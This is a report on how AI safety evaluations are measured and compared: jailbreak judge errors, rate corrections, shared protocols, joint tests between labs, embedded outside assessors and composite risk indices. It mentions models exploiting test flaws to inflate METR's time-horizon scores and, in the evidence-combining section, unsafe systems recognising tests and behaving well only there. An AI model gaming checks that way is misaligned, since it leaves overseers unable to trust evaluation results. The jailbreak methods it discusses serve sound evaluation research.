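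Judge errors have reversed a ranking of two models by attack success rate. In a 2024 jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique first released in 2025, gives another example from OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge found that o1 resisted about 87.5% of 313 jailbreak requests and Sonnet about 79%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. After people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, which could easily differ by chance. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart. Beyer and colleagues also say that OpenAI's larger internal tests still support its overall conclusion.

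A judge can also agree with a better one on most responses and still miss the harmful ones. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, harmful compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, the reference judge found 128 compliant responses and Llama 3.1 8B found none, yet the two agreed on 78% of the labels because most of the responses were plain refusals. The three smallest judges often labelled harmful answers as evasive when the answers were written as fiction or history. Without those three judges, the highest compliance rate was still two to three times the lowest.

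The reference judge was also a language model, and it probably missed some harmful answers. Human labellers found compliance in about 27% of sampled responses from the first set and 28% from the second, while the reference judge's rates on the same responses were 16.5% and 15%.

False positives are especially damaging when an attack gets many tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If those errors are independent, then with 392 tries per goal the judge will record at least one success on 98% of goals, the same rate as for an attack with a real 1% chance of working on each try. In practice, a judge's errors tend to cluster on particular requests, which would lower the figure, but someone still has to read the supposed successes to check them.

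*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect using 6,642 human-labelled responses. In one comparison, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of each request had the highest success rate according to the automated judge. It had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful. This correction can only lower a rate, because it doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

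The four judges in that study did only slightly better than a coin flip on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The researchers collected labels only for responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so the four judges would do much better on ordinary refusals. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

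### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, evaluators can work backwards from the measured rate. Solving the equation for *a* gives

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for System B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, so the false difference disappears.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. Evaluators estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a set of human-labeled responses and put the estimates into the formula.

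Estimating the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels adds uncertainty. Suppose evaluators estimate these rates on System B from 100 true successes and 100 failures. Even if they could run the attack an unlimited number of times, the corrected rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With the same number of labels for System A, the margin on the difference between the systems would be about 13 points. The margin grows as TPR and FPR get closer together, and if they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

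It is tempting to save money by estimating the error rates on one system and using them for both. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly a success. But Systems A and B break that condition. With System B's error rates, System A's corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Sharing error rates always has this effect on a gap, because the FPR cancels out and leaves

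corrected difference = measured difference / (TPR − FPR)

Applying the same correction to both systems divides the measured difference in their success rates by TPR − FPR. This value is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, so the correction enlarges the difference and never reverses it. If the measured rates rank the systems in the wrong order, the corrected rates will too, by a wider margin.

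Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on a knowledge test. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but the judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the judge's errors put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded the true difference. Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

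Fiedler also tried PPI++, a method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor. It put the right model ahead, but by about 15 points. The experiment was not a safety test, and the judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. When a judge is that bad, money is better spent on having people label more of the responses than on a more elaborate correction.

The formula for *a* also applies to single responses. If a goal counts as achieved when the judge flags any of 50 responses, evaluators need the error rates of that whole procedure, because a judge with a low false positive rate on one response can have a very high rate across 50.

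### Small datasets and inconsistent settings

Random variation makes a measured success rate imprecise even when the judge is perfect. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Researchers often use only part of a benchmark to save money. Beyer and colleagues cite studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, and found that researchers often explain their selection poorly or not at all.

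Small differences in software can matter as much. GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests varied across several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended conversation format, 85% with the default format from a popular software library, and 71% with the model's weights stored less precisely to save memory. Leaving out the system prompt cut the rate to 47%. With only 100 requests, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the drop to 47% is too large for that.

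Other errors are very hard to notice. Llama 2 starts each reply with a special space token that doesn't appear in the displayed text. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps without allowing for this token, the attack succeeded on 63% of requests, compared with 91% when they handled it correctly. A developer who tested a defence with the faulty version might have credited it with a 28-point reduction in attack success that the bug had caused.

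A bigger dataset reduces random variation, but it doesn't fix a bug, a biased judge or a mismatch in the number of tries. With 100,000 requests, Systems A and B would still score about 46% and 60%, and the narrow confidence intervals would make the false difference look certain.

### When a rough comparison is enough

Beyer and colleagues also present the case against their own position. Attacks can require hundreds of thousands of computations per request, so demanding large datasets would exclude researchers with small budgets. Small tests let these researchers try more ideas, and 50 requests are enough when an effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 requests, its true success rate on similar requests is probably between 78% and 97%. If the defence was claimed to have a failure rate near zero, this result is enough to show that it doesn't work, provided someone has read the 45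 responses to confirm that the attack succeeded.

They also point out that other fields have made progress with poor measurements. Researchers have long criticised the standard scores for image generators as biased and inconsistent with human opinion, yet the generators improved rapidly. Because language is ambiguous, a perfect judge of harm may be impossible, and gradually improving imperfect judges may be the only practical option.

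This is a good argument for using rough comparisons to choose what to study next. A researcher who follows a false lead loses some time, and later work can correct the mistake. The argument is less convincing for security research, where flawed tests helped weak image defences seem effective until someone attacked them properly. It is weaker still for deciding which of two products is safe enough to release, because the difference between their attack success rates may be smaller than the error from the judge or the settings.

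The larger the difference between two attack success rates, the rougher the comparison can be. If two attacks get the same number of tries and their success rates differ by 80 percentage points, most of the errors described here won't explain the gap, unless the judge is badly wrong about one of the attacks. A 10-point gap could come from the choice of conversation format alone.

Some red teaming doesn't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to tests whose results someone might compare, and accept that red teaming can also serve as an "existence proof". If a tester gets a model to give working instructions for a serious crime, the developer has a problem to fix, whether the tester needed one try or 392 and whether or not the requests were a fair sample. An expert can check the answer without knowing the judge's average error rate.

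Testers who only want to find failures can change tactics halfway through, follow a hunch or spend a week on one strange response. These choices make them more likely to find something new, but also make the number of failures they find a poor measure of safety. If a team finds twelve failures in one model and five in its successor, the new model may be safer, or the team may have had less time or worse luck.

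## Shared protocols, reporting rules and joint tests

Evaluators could avoid many of these mismatches by agreeing on the number of tries, the judge and the settings before testing. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance on how much of a test has to match. The network recommends always scoring every model with the same criteria and graders. Whether to also use the same prompts and settings depends on what the evaluators want to find out.

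Identical prompts can make a comparison unfair. Suppose evaluators ask two models 100 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tell both to reply with a single letter. Model A gets 70 right and Model B gets 50. Model B gets 85 when the prompt lets it work through each problem first, but Model A gets only 72 with its best prompt. If the threat model is an attacker who will keep trying prompts until one works, Model B is the greater danger, which the single-letter scores don't show. A company that plans to run either model with the single-letter prompt should still use those scores.

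The problem is bigger for agents, because their results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and handles errors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated network attacks when the harness condensed the record of its earlier work. Evaluators who gave every model the same harness without this feature would understate what GPT-5.5 can do. Results also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a similar test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit, so a score at one token budget may understate what the model can do with a larger one.

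Evaluators need a shared rule about cheating to score models identically. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a set reliability, with length defined as the time the task takes a person. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Two evaluators using the same prompts could therefore report estimates that differ by a factor of two if only one of them read the transcripts to find such cases.

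### Tuning a prompt for each model

Letting evaluators tune their prompts adds a source of error. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt. Chance makes each score vary by about 5 points, so the best of the 20 would be around 59% if the scores varied independently. The real inflation would be smaller because the prompts share the same questions. The model would still look better than an equally accurate model tested with one prompt, even though tuning hadn't improved it.

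The network therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest for the final test. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that might leave 25, and a score of 50% on 25 questions has a margin of error of about 20 points. The network acknowledges that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. With a small benchmark, evaluators may have to choose between having enough questions to tune for the model's best performance and having enough left to measure that performance precisely.

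Unequal effort is harder to correct. Evaluators who have worked with one company's models for years will tune them better than they tune a newcomer's. The network asks for a record of every change and its effect, which lets readers spot uneven tuning but doesn't prevent it. For direct comparisons, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and choosing one harness or a small set in advance.

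OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as a possible common harness for coding agents. Codex CLI is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but it may work better with OpenAI's models than with other companies'. Evaluators would compare companies' models more reliably by using at least two harnesses from different developers and checking whether the ranking changes.

### What the guidance leaves out

The network's guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out red teaming and other tests of safeguards, propensity tests, uplift studies, tests of agents, expert assessments and open-world evaluations. For some of these, it refers readers to other sources, such as RAND's advice on uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret a result. An evaluator who followed all of it could learn how well a model answers chemistry questions, but not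 whether the model's filters work or whether the answers would help a novice.

OpenAI extends the same approach to safeguards, recommending that testers use the strongest credible attack for a stated adversary and budget, which may mean building a different attack for each system. The UK AI Security Institute did this for GPT-5.5. After its experts found a universal jailbreak, they built a harness that applied it automatically throughout a long task. Testing the jailbreak only in short conversations could have understated the harm it made possible. OpenAI also warns that giving testers a much larger budget than a real attacker would have can exaggerate the danger. Its playbook doesn't settle how to test propensities either.

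Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science haven't agreed on whether evaluations need a threat model. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's summary of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego with companies, reports that members agreed evaluators should specify their purpose in advance. They left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to harm. Participants pointed out that some evaluations, such as public performance benchmarks, aren't about risk. That is a good reason to exempt those evaluations, but without a risk model nobody can say what a safety test's result means for risk.

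### What each instrument fixes

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing that the agency opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a jailbreak benchmark, and in 2026 Anthropic drafted a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Researchers also share code, such as AdversariaLLM, an open-source toolbox for jailbreak research.

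| Instrument | What it fixes | What it leaves open or only asks evaluators to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Nothing, since its practices are voluntary | The benchmark, the way of running it and the analysis |
| STREAM | The details that a report should contain | The test itself, the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation |
| OpenAI's playbook | Tasks, scoring and budget, but only for direct comparisons | The harness, the elicitation, and checks for cheating, refusals and leaked answers |
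| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | The baseline test, the attacks and the judge | Whether these attacks suit a particular threat model |
| Anthropic's severity scale | Four measures of a jailbreak and five levels of severity | How testers search for jailbreaks, and when to raise a grade |
| AdversariaLLM | The code for attacks, datasets and judges | Which of these to use, and with what settings |

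NIST has also asked readers when benchmarks are more or less useful than other evaluation paradigms, so its draft doesn't settle that choice.

### Better reports, not better tests

STREAM's checklist begins with the threat model. A report should explain which capability and threat the test is about, and which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It should then describe the test items, grading, model version, elicitation and human baseline. Finally, it should state what evidence would prove the developers' conclusion wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

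Details like these keep readers from treating two different tests as comparable because they share a name. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, but OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, but it means the score isn't comparable with one from the original version, where a model can guess.

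McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for carefully describing a benchmark with 20 badly chosen questions. The description would still be useful, because readers could see that the benchmark was bad.

STREAM can also serve as a rubric for auditing developers, and earlier reviews suggest that many would score poorly. McCaslin and colleagues cite reviews that found safety reports often left out basic methods. Some reports compared models with people without making clear how expert those people were. Because these reviews came before STREAM, they show why a standard was needed but don't measure how well developers now follow it.

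A broader audit, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including training data and use after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

### Measuring jailbreaks in a common way

MLCommons tests each model twice, once with ordinary harmful prompts and once with a standard set of jailbreaks. One automated judge scores both runs. The headline result is the difference:

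resilience gap = baseline safety score − safety score under attack

In the first version, 0.5, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 got a lower grade. Five models that also accept images lost 25.27 points on average.

The gap measures well how much the attacks changed a model's score, but it is a poor way to choose the safer model. Suppose one model's score falls from 95 to 75 and another's from 65 to 55. The second has half the gap, yet it gives more harmful answers in both conditions. A model that answered every harmful request even without a jailbreak would have no gap. Buyers should therefore look first at the score under attack.

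The same judge can still make different errors in the two runs. In material for version 0.7, published in February 2026, MLCommons advises checking the judge separately on each kind of attack, because an average can hide the kinds it assesses poorly. That release sorts attacks by how they work, so that different organisations can show they have covered the same kinds. MLCommons emphasises that the release isn't a new benchmark.

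A jailbreak benchmark counts successes, and Anthropic's scale grades how much a particular jailbreak matters. The scale has four measures:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different hacking tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

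Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. For example, they can raise it for a jailbreak that is narrow and secret but has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because adding the scores could rank it too low.

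A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is graded. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but the average grade could fall because public hacking tools improved, not because safeguards did. Assessors could also disagree about which tools attackers already have, so every grade should come with a date and a list of those tools.

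AdversariaLLM provides shared code for comparing attacks. It includes twelve attacks and seven datasets, and it records how much compute each attack uses. Some of its creators also worked on Beyer and colleagues' critique of jailbreak research. If researchers all use the same code, they only have to fix a bug like the mishandled token in GCG once, but an undiscovered bug would distort all their results in the same way.

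### When several evaluators test the same models

The network's members have run three joint exercises. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that tested the academic knowledge and multilingual ability of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and whether it made false statements about a supplied text.

The second exercise, led by Singapore in February 2025, tested safeguards in different languages. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, and both people and an automated judge scored the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated judge.

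These differences are hard to interpret because a worse score in Telugu than in French could come from the model, the translation, the automated judge, or stricter human reviewers. The participants recommended clearer instructions for reviewers and translations that suit the local culture. Having bilingual reviewers score a sample in both languages would also help separate differences between reviewers from differences in the model.

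The third exercise, later in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. Because agent testing was so new, the participants mainly studied the testing methods and didn't try to rank the models.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal tests through the other's API, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks, made false statements, schemed, and followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly for tendencies such as sycophancy and willingness to help with misuse.

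The two companies chose different tests because each wanted to find problems that the other had missed. This made the exercise better at finding problems than at ranking models. Each company also knew its own models better than the other's, so it could have brought out more of their abilities or weaknesses.

The scoring rule could also change which models scored higher. In OpenAI's tests on factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements. A rule that penalises only false statements would favour the Claude models, and one that rewards correct answers could favour OpenAI's.

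Where the tests overlapped, they were more persuasive than either company's tests of its own models. OpenAI found that o3 resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models did. Anthropic, which had little reason to favor a competitor's model, also found that o3 behaved well, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped much more readily with simulated misuse. Both companies have since replaced these models, so the results provide little evidence about their current products.

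In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks about another round of joint tests. According to a Chinese summary of the report, Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the proposed agreement would be legally binding and neither company would keep the other's data. It would cover only models already on sale, so testers would find any problems only after customers had the model.

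### Training to the test

Once a benchmark becomes a standard, developers have a strong reason to do well on it. They can train on the published questions, or on similar new ones, and raise the score without making the model safer in other situations. A developer may also train on the questions by accident, because they can end up in training data collected from the internet.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends keeping part of every benchmark private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably trained on the public set. ISED says evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can write new training questions from published ones. NIST is also setting up a voluntary programme to test models on data their developers haven't seen,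 according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Even on unseen data, a developer who can submit many versions and publish only the best result will get a higher score by chance, just like an evaluator who picks the best of 20 prompts.

Secrecy makes faults in a benchmark harder to find. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-duplicates in AdvBench only because it is public. A private benchmark could have the same fault for years without anyone outside noticing. But evaluators can't publish questions that explain how to make a weapon, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak would help attackers.

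As a compromise, ISED would give different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would learn how evaluators created and checked the questions, and might see invented examples. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could see more, and the developer would get the details needed to fix the model. STREAM similarly suggests showing sensitive details to an independent third party, whose statement would appear in the published report. This works only if the third party has the time and expertise to criticise the test, so its statement should describe what it checked.

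ISED also warns that rigid standards can encourage gaming and discourage new methods, which is a good reason to be stricter about disclosure than about methods. If the set of attacks is fixed, a developer can train a model to pass it, a risk that FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards has to account for. Requiring evaluators to report their number of tries doesn't create this risk.

### Who decides what outsiders examine

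Developers help write the standards for testing their own products. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the company's playbook as a basis for such standards. OpenAI has practical experience that few outsiders can match, and much of its advice would expose weaknesses in its own models, but the company has an interest in which tests become standard.

In September 2026 OpenAI published priorities for the outside organisations that assess it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these include checking whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Under OpenAI's principles, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. The delay protects users while an attack still works, but the published report then describes a system that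 has changed, so assessors need to retest the fix before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that month to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a different task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Dividing the work covers more topics but gives the assessors little chance to check one another's conclusions.

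Critics told NPR that the access falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most useful concerns. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

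Apollo secured some useful protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the agreement's terms. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

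The scope of an assessment can matter as much as the assessor's access. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for what it does) and can set its own priorities within that run. If METR finds nothing, that result will apply only to that run, and a smaller run with badly designed rewards could still have produced a more dangerous model.

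## Combining several kinds of evidence in one judgement

OpenAI's pilots will produce findings from four organisations, each looking at a different part of OpenAI's work. The company's own tests add benchmark scores, red-teaming results and monitoring records. Someone then has to turn all of this into a single decision, such as whether to release a model.

### Tests that fail together

The simplest way to combine two results is to multiply their likelihood ratios. This is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that an unsafe system's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other.

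Suppose a safe system always passes two tests, while an unsafe one passes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes both 5% of the time, so the joint likelihood ratio is 0.05. When a system passes both, a 20% prior probability that it is unsafe (odds of 1 to 4) falls to about 1.2% (odds of 1 to 80).

Now add a 30% chance that an unsafe system recognises both tests and behaves well throughout. The other 70% of the time it recognises neither, and the original probabilities apply. The chance of passing both becomes

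0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335

and the 20% falls only to about 7.7%. The same two clean results now leave the system more than six times as likely to be unsafe.

Measuring each test's weakness separately doesn't fully solve this. When the chance that it recognizes the test is included, an unsafe system passes the first test 65% of the time and the second 37%. An evaluator who multiplied these figures would get 0.24, and a final probability of 5.7% that the system is unsafe. That is still too low, because a system that recognizes one test also recognizes the other.

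Adding more tests of the same kind helps very little, because the ratio can't fall below 0.3 and the probability that the system is unsafe therefore stays at about 7% or higher. Passing a test that an unsafe system passes only 10% of the time, whether or not it recognised the others, would lower that probability from 7.7% to 0.8%. Records of real use might provide such evidence if the model had no reason to suspect a test.

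The same arithmetic applies to shared causes other than recognition. Two tests may use the same judge, which overlooks harmful answers written as fiction, or two teams may use the same attack toolkit. Each way of combining results handles shared causes differently.

| Method | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential screening | Run cheap tests first, and costly ones only where these raise concern | Detailed results for the systems that raised concern | Whatever the costly tests would have found in the other systems |
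| Composite score | Put all results on one scale and average them | A rough overall ranking | Which threat each result is about, and which results share a cause |
| Profile | Give a separate result for each threat model | Strengths and weaknesses against each threat | An overall ranking, and links between the threats |
| Safety case | Set out claims and the evidence for each | The reasoning, including which claims rest on others | Easy comparison, because each developer writes its own argument |

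### Cheap tests first

Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe. A screening test that takes few resources flags 16 of the unsafe models and 20 of the safe ones, so evaluators run a more resource-intensive test on only 36 models. If the second test catches 95% of the unsafe models it examines, the two stages together catch 76% of all the unsafe models, fewer than either test would catch alone. The screening test clears the other 64 models, including four unsafe ones, and evaluators don't test those again.

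The quick screening test should therefore err on the side of raising concern. In its search for universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI required success on only half of the first eight goals. If those eight were a random sample, a jailbreak that just met the final 75% threshold would pass this check more than 97% of the time.

The choice of a quick first test depends on the threat model. In Che and colleagues' study of unlearning, prompt attacks suggested that one method had removed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. Evaluators who tried prompts first and stopped there would have judged the model safe even against attackers who have the weights. For this threat, a few steps of fine-tuning would have been a better first test and almost as quick.

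Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger screen, in which the company searched 481 million records for further incidents. The first stage kept only records with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. This filter is sensible for finding break-ins over the internet, but it would work poorly for finding a model that quietly damaged files inside the company, since a record of that might contain no public IP address.

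A screen also needs a rule for moving to the next stage, and developers are tempted to adjust the rule once they have seen the results. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers specify in advance which intermediate results would trigger further action. Its example is Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to develop novel biological or chemical weapons, but added protections against that risk. The decision was cautious, but outsiders can't tell which result prompted it or whether a similar result would lead to the same decision again.

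Evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

### One index for everything

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present an index covering the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The index draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and scores 18 models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

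Models may have seen the published items in training, so the original wording doesn't count towards the score. Emmerson and colleagues instead test models on four altered forms of each item, including a more casual version and a longer scenario with invented documents and some pressure to comply. Users can average the scores across these versions or, for a worst-case view, keep only the lowest score for each item.

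The choice between average and worst-case scores matters a great deal for some models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72.4, but Llama's worst-case score is 35.8 and Gemma's is 50.3. The worst-case score is closer to what a persistent attacker would find, but it depends on the number of versions. A model that passed each of five versions independently 90% of the time would average 90 and have a worst-case score of 59, which would fall further with more versions.

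Users can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If s is the safety score and c is a capability score from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the combined score is

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where w runs from 0 to 1. Take a capable model with s = 90 and c = 60, and a weaker one with s = 70 and c = 30. At w = 0 the capable model leads by 90 to 70. At w = 0.5 it trails by 60 to 70, and the order changes at a w of about 0.31. Emmerson and colleagues use this slider to make clear that risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how it behaves. But the capability score measures general intelligence, so it may be a poor guide to skill at making weapons.

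Critics of composite scores often object that the weights are arbitrary, and the choice of weights can change a ranking when overall scores are close. In the index's published overview, xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3, which match plain averages of their four risk scores. Counting cyberattacks double would widen xAI's lead to 61.9 against 59.6, while counting manipulation double would put Z.ai ahead by 57.0 to 55.9.

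Larger gaps between models' overall scores are less sensitive to the choice of weights. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 120 models on safety, security and privacy, then recalculated the ranking under six sets of priorities and 10,000 random sets of weights. Models mostly stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within it changed. Even a stable ranking can hide a serious decline in one area. GPT-5 ranked first overall and scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower.

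Reweighting an index can't account for a threat that the index doesn't test. Emmerson and colleagues give OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an average of 83.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.7, and the two models' worst-case scores are also within a point of each other. But anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI researchers trained its refusals down to almost zero. The index tests how models respond to different requests, not how they behave after someone has altered their weights. Its scores therefore can't be used to compare the two models' safety against an attacker who can fine-tune a model.

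A second objection is that evaluators use different protocols. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found that evaluators had not consistently applied any single protocol covering several aspects of safety to the leading models. It recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures separately. The objection is strong against any index assembled from developers' published scores, but weaker against the index from Emmerson and colleagues, who ran every test themselves under the same conditions. Their index still averages benchmarks with different scoring rules and levels of difficulty, so a score of 70 on one may represent more danger than a 70 on another.

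The altered items add some uncertainty. One person compared 96 of them with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

Emmerson and colleagues say that the index doesn't certify a model as safe or legally compliant, but readers may miss this. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent.

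### Levels for different attackers

A profile avoids averaging across threats, but evaluators still have to combine the evidence about each threat. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, sketches a way to combine results on all of a deployment's protections, including access controls and monitoring after release, into "safeguard levels". Evaluators could then judge whether the deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker.

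Filters and identity checks, for example, might stop a lone novice but fail against a group with stolen business accounts. An index would give the deployment one grade, while GovAI's approach would pass it against the novice and fail it against the group. Developers often offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms, so GovAI also wants them to assess each major deployment separately.

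Safeguard levels don't remove the weighting problem, because someone still has to decide how to combine the protections. Averaging them would be a bad choice, since excellent monitoring can't compensate for model weights that anyone can download. It makes more sense to ask whether the attacker being considered can get around all of the protections. GovAI calls its framework preliminary, and it covers only biological misuse, so it is an idea for a standard and not yet an alternative to a working index.

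Evaluators should also keep different kinds of evidence about one threat apart. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that two comparable test scores may not support the same conclusion about a model's underlying capability, its safeguards, or how much it helps people (NTI, 2026). For example, a model that refuses to answer and one that lacks the knowledge to answer can get identical scores on a biology test.

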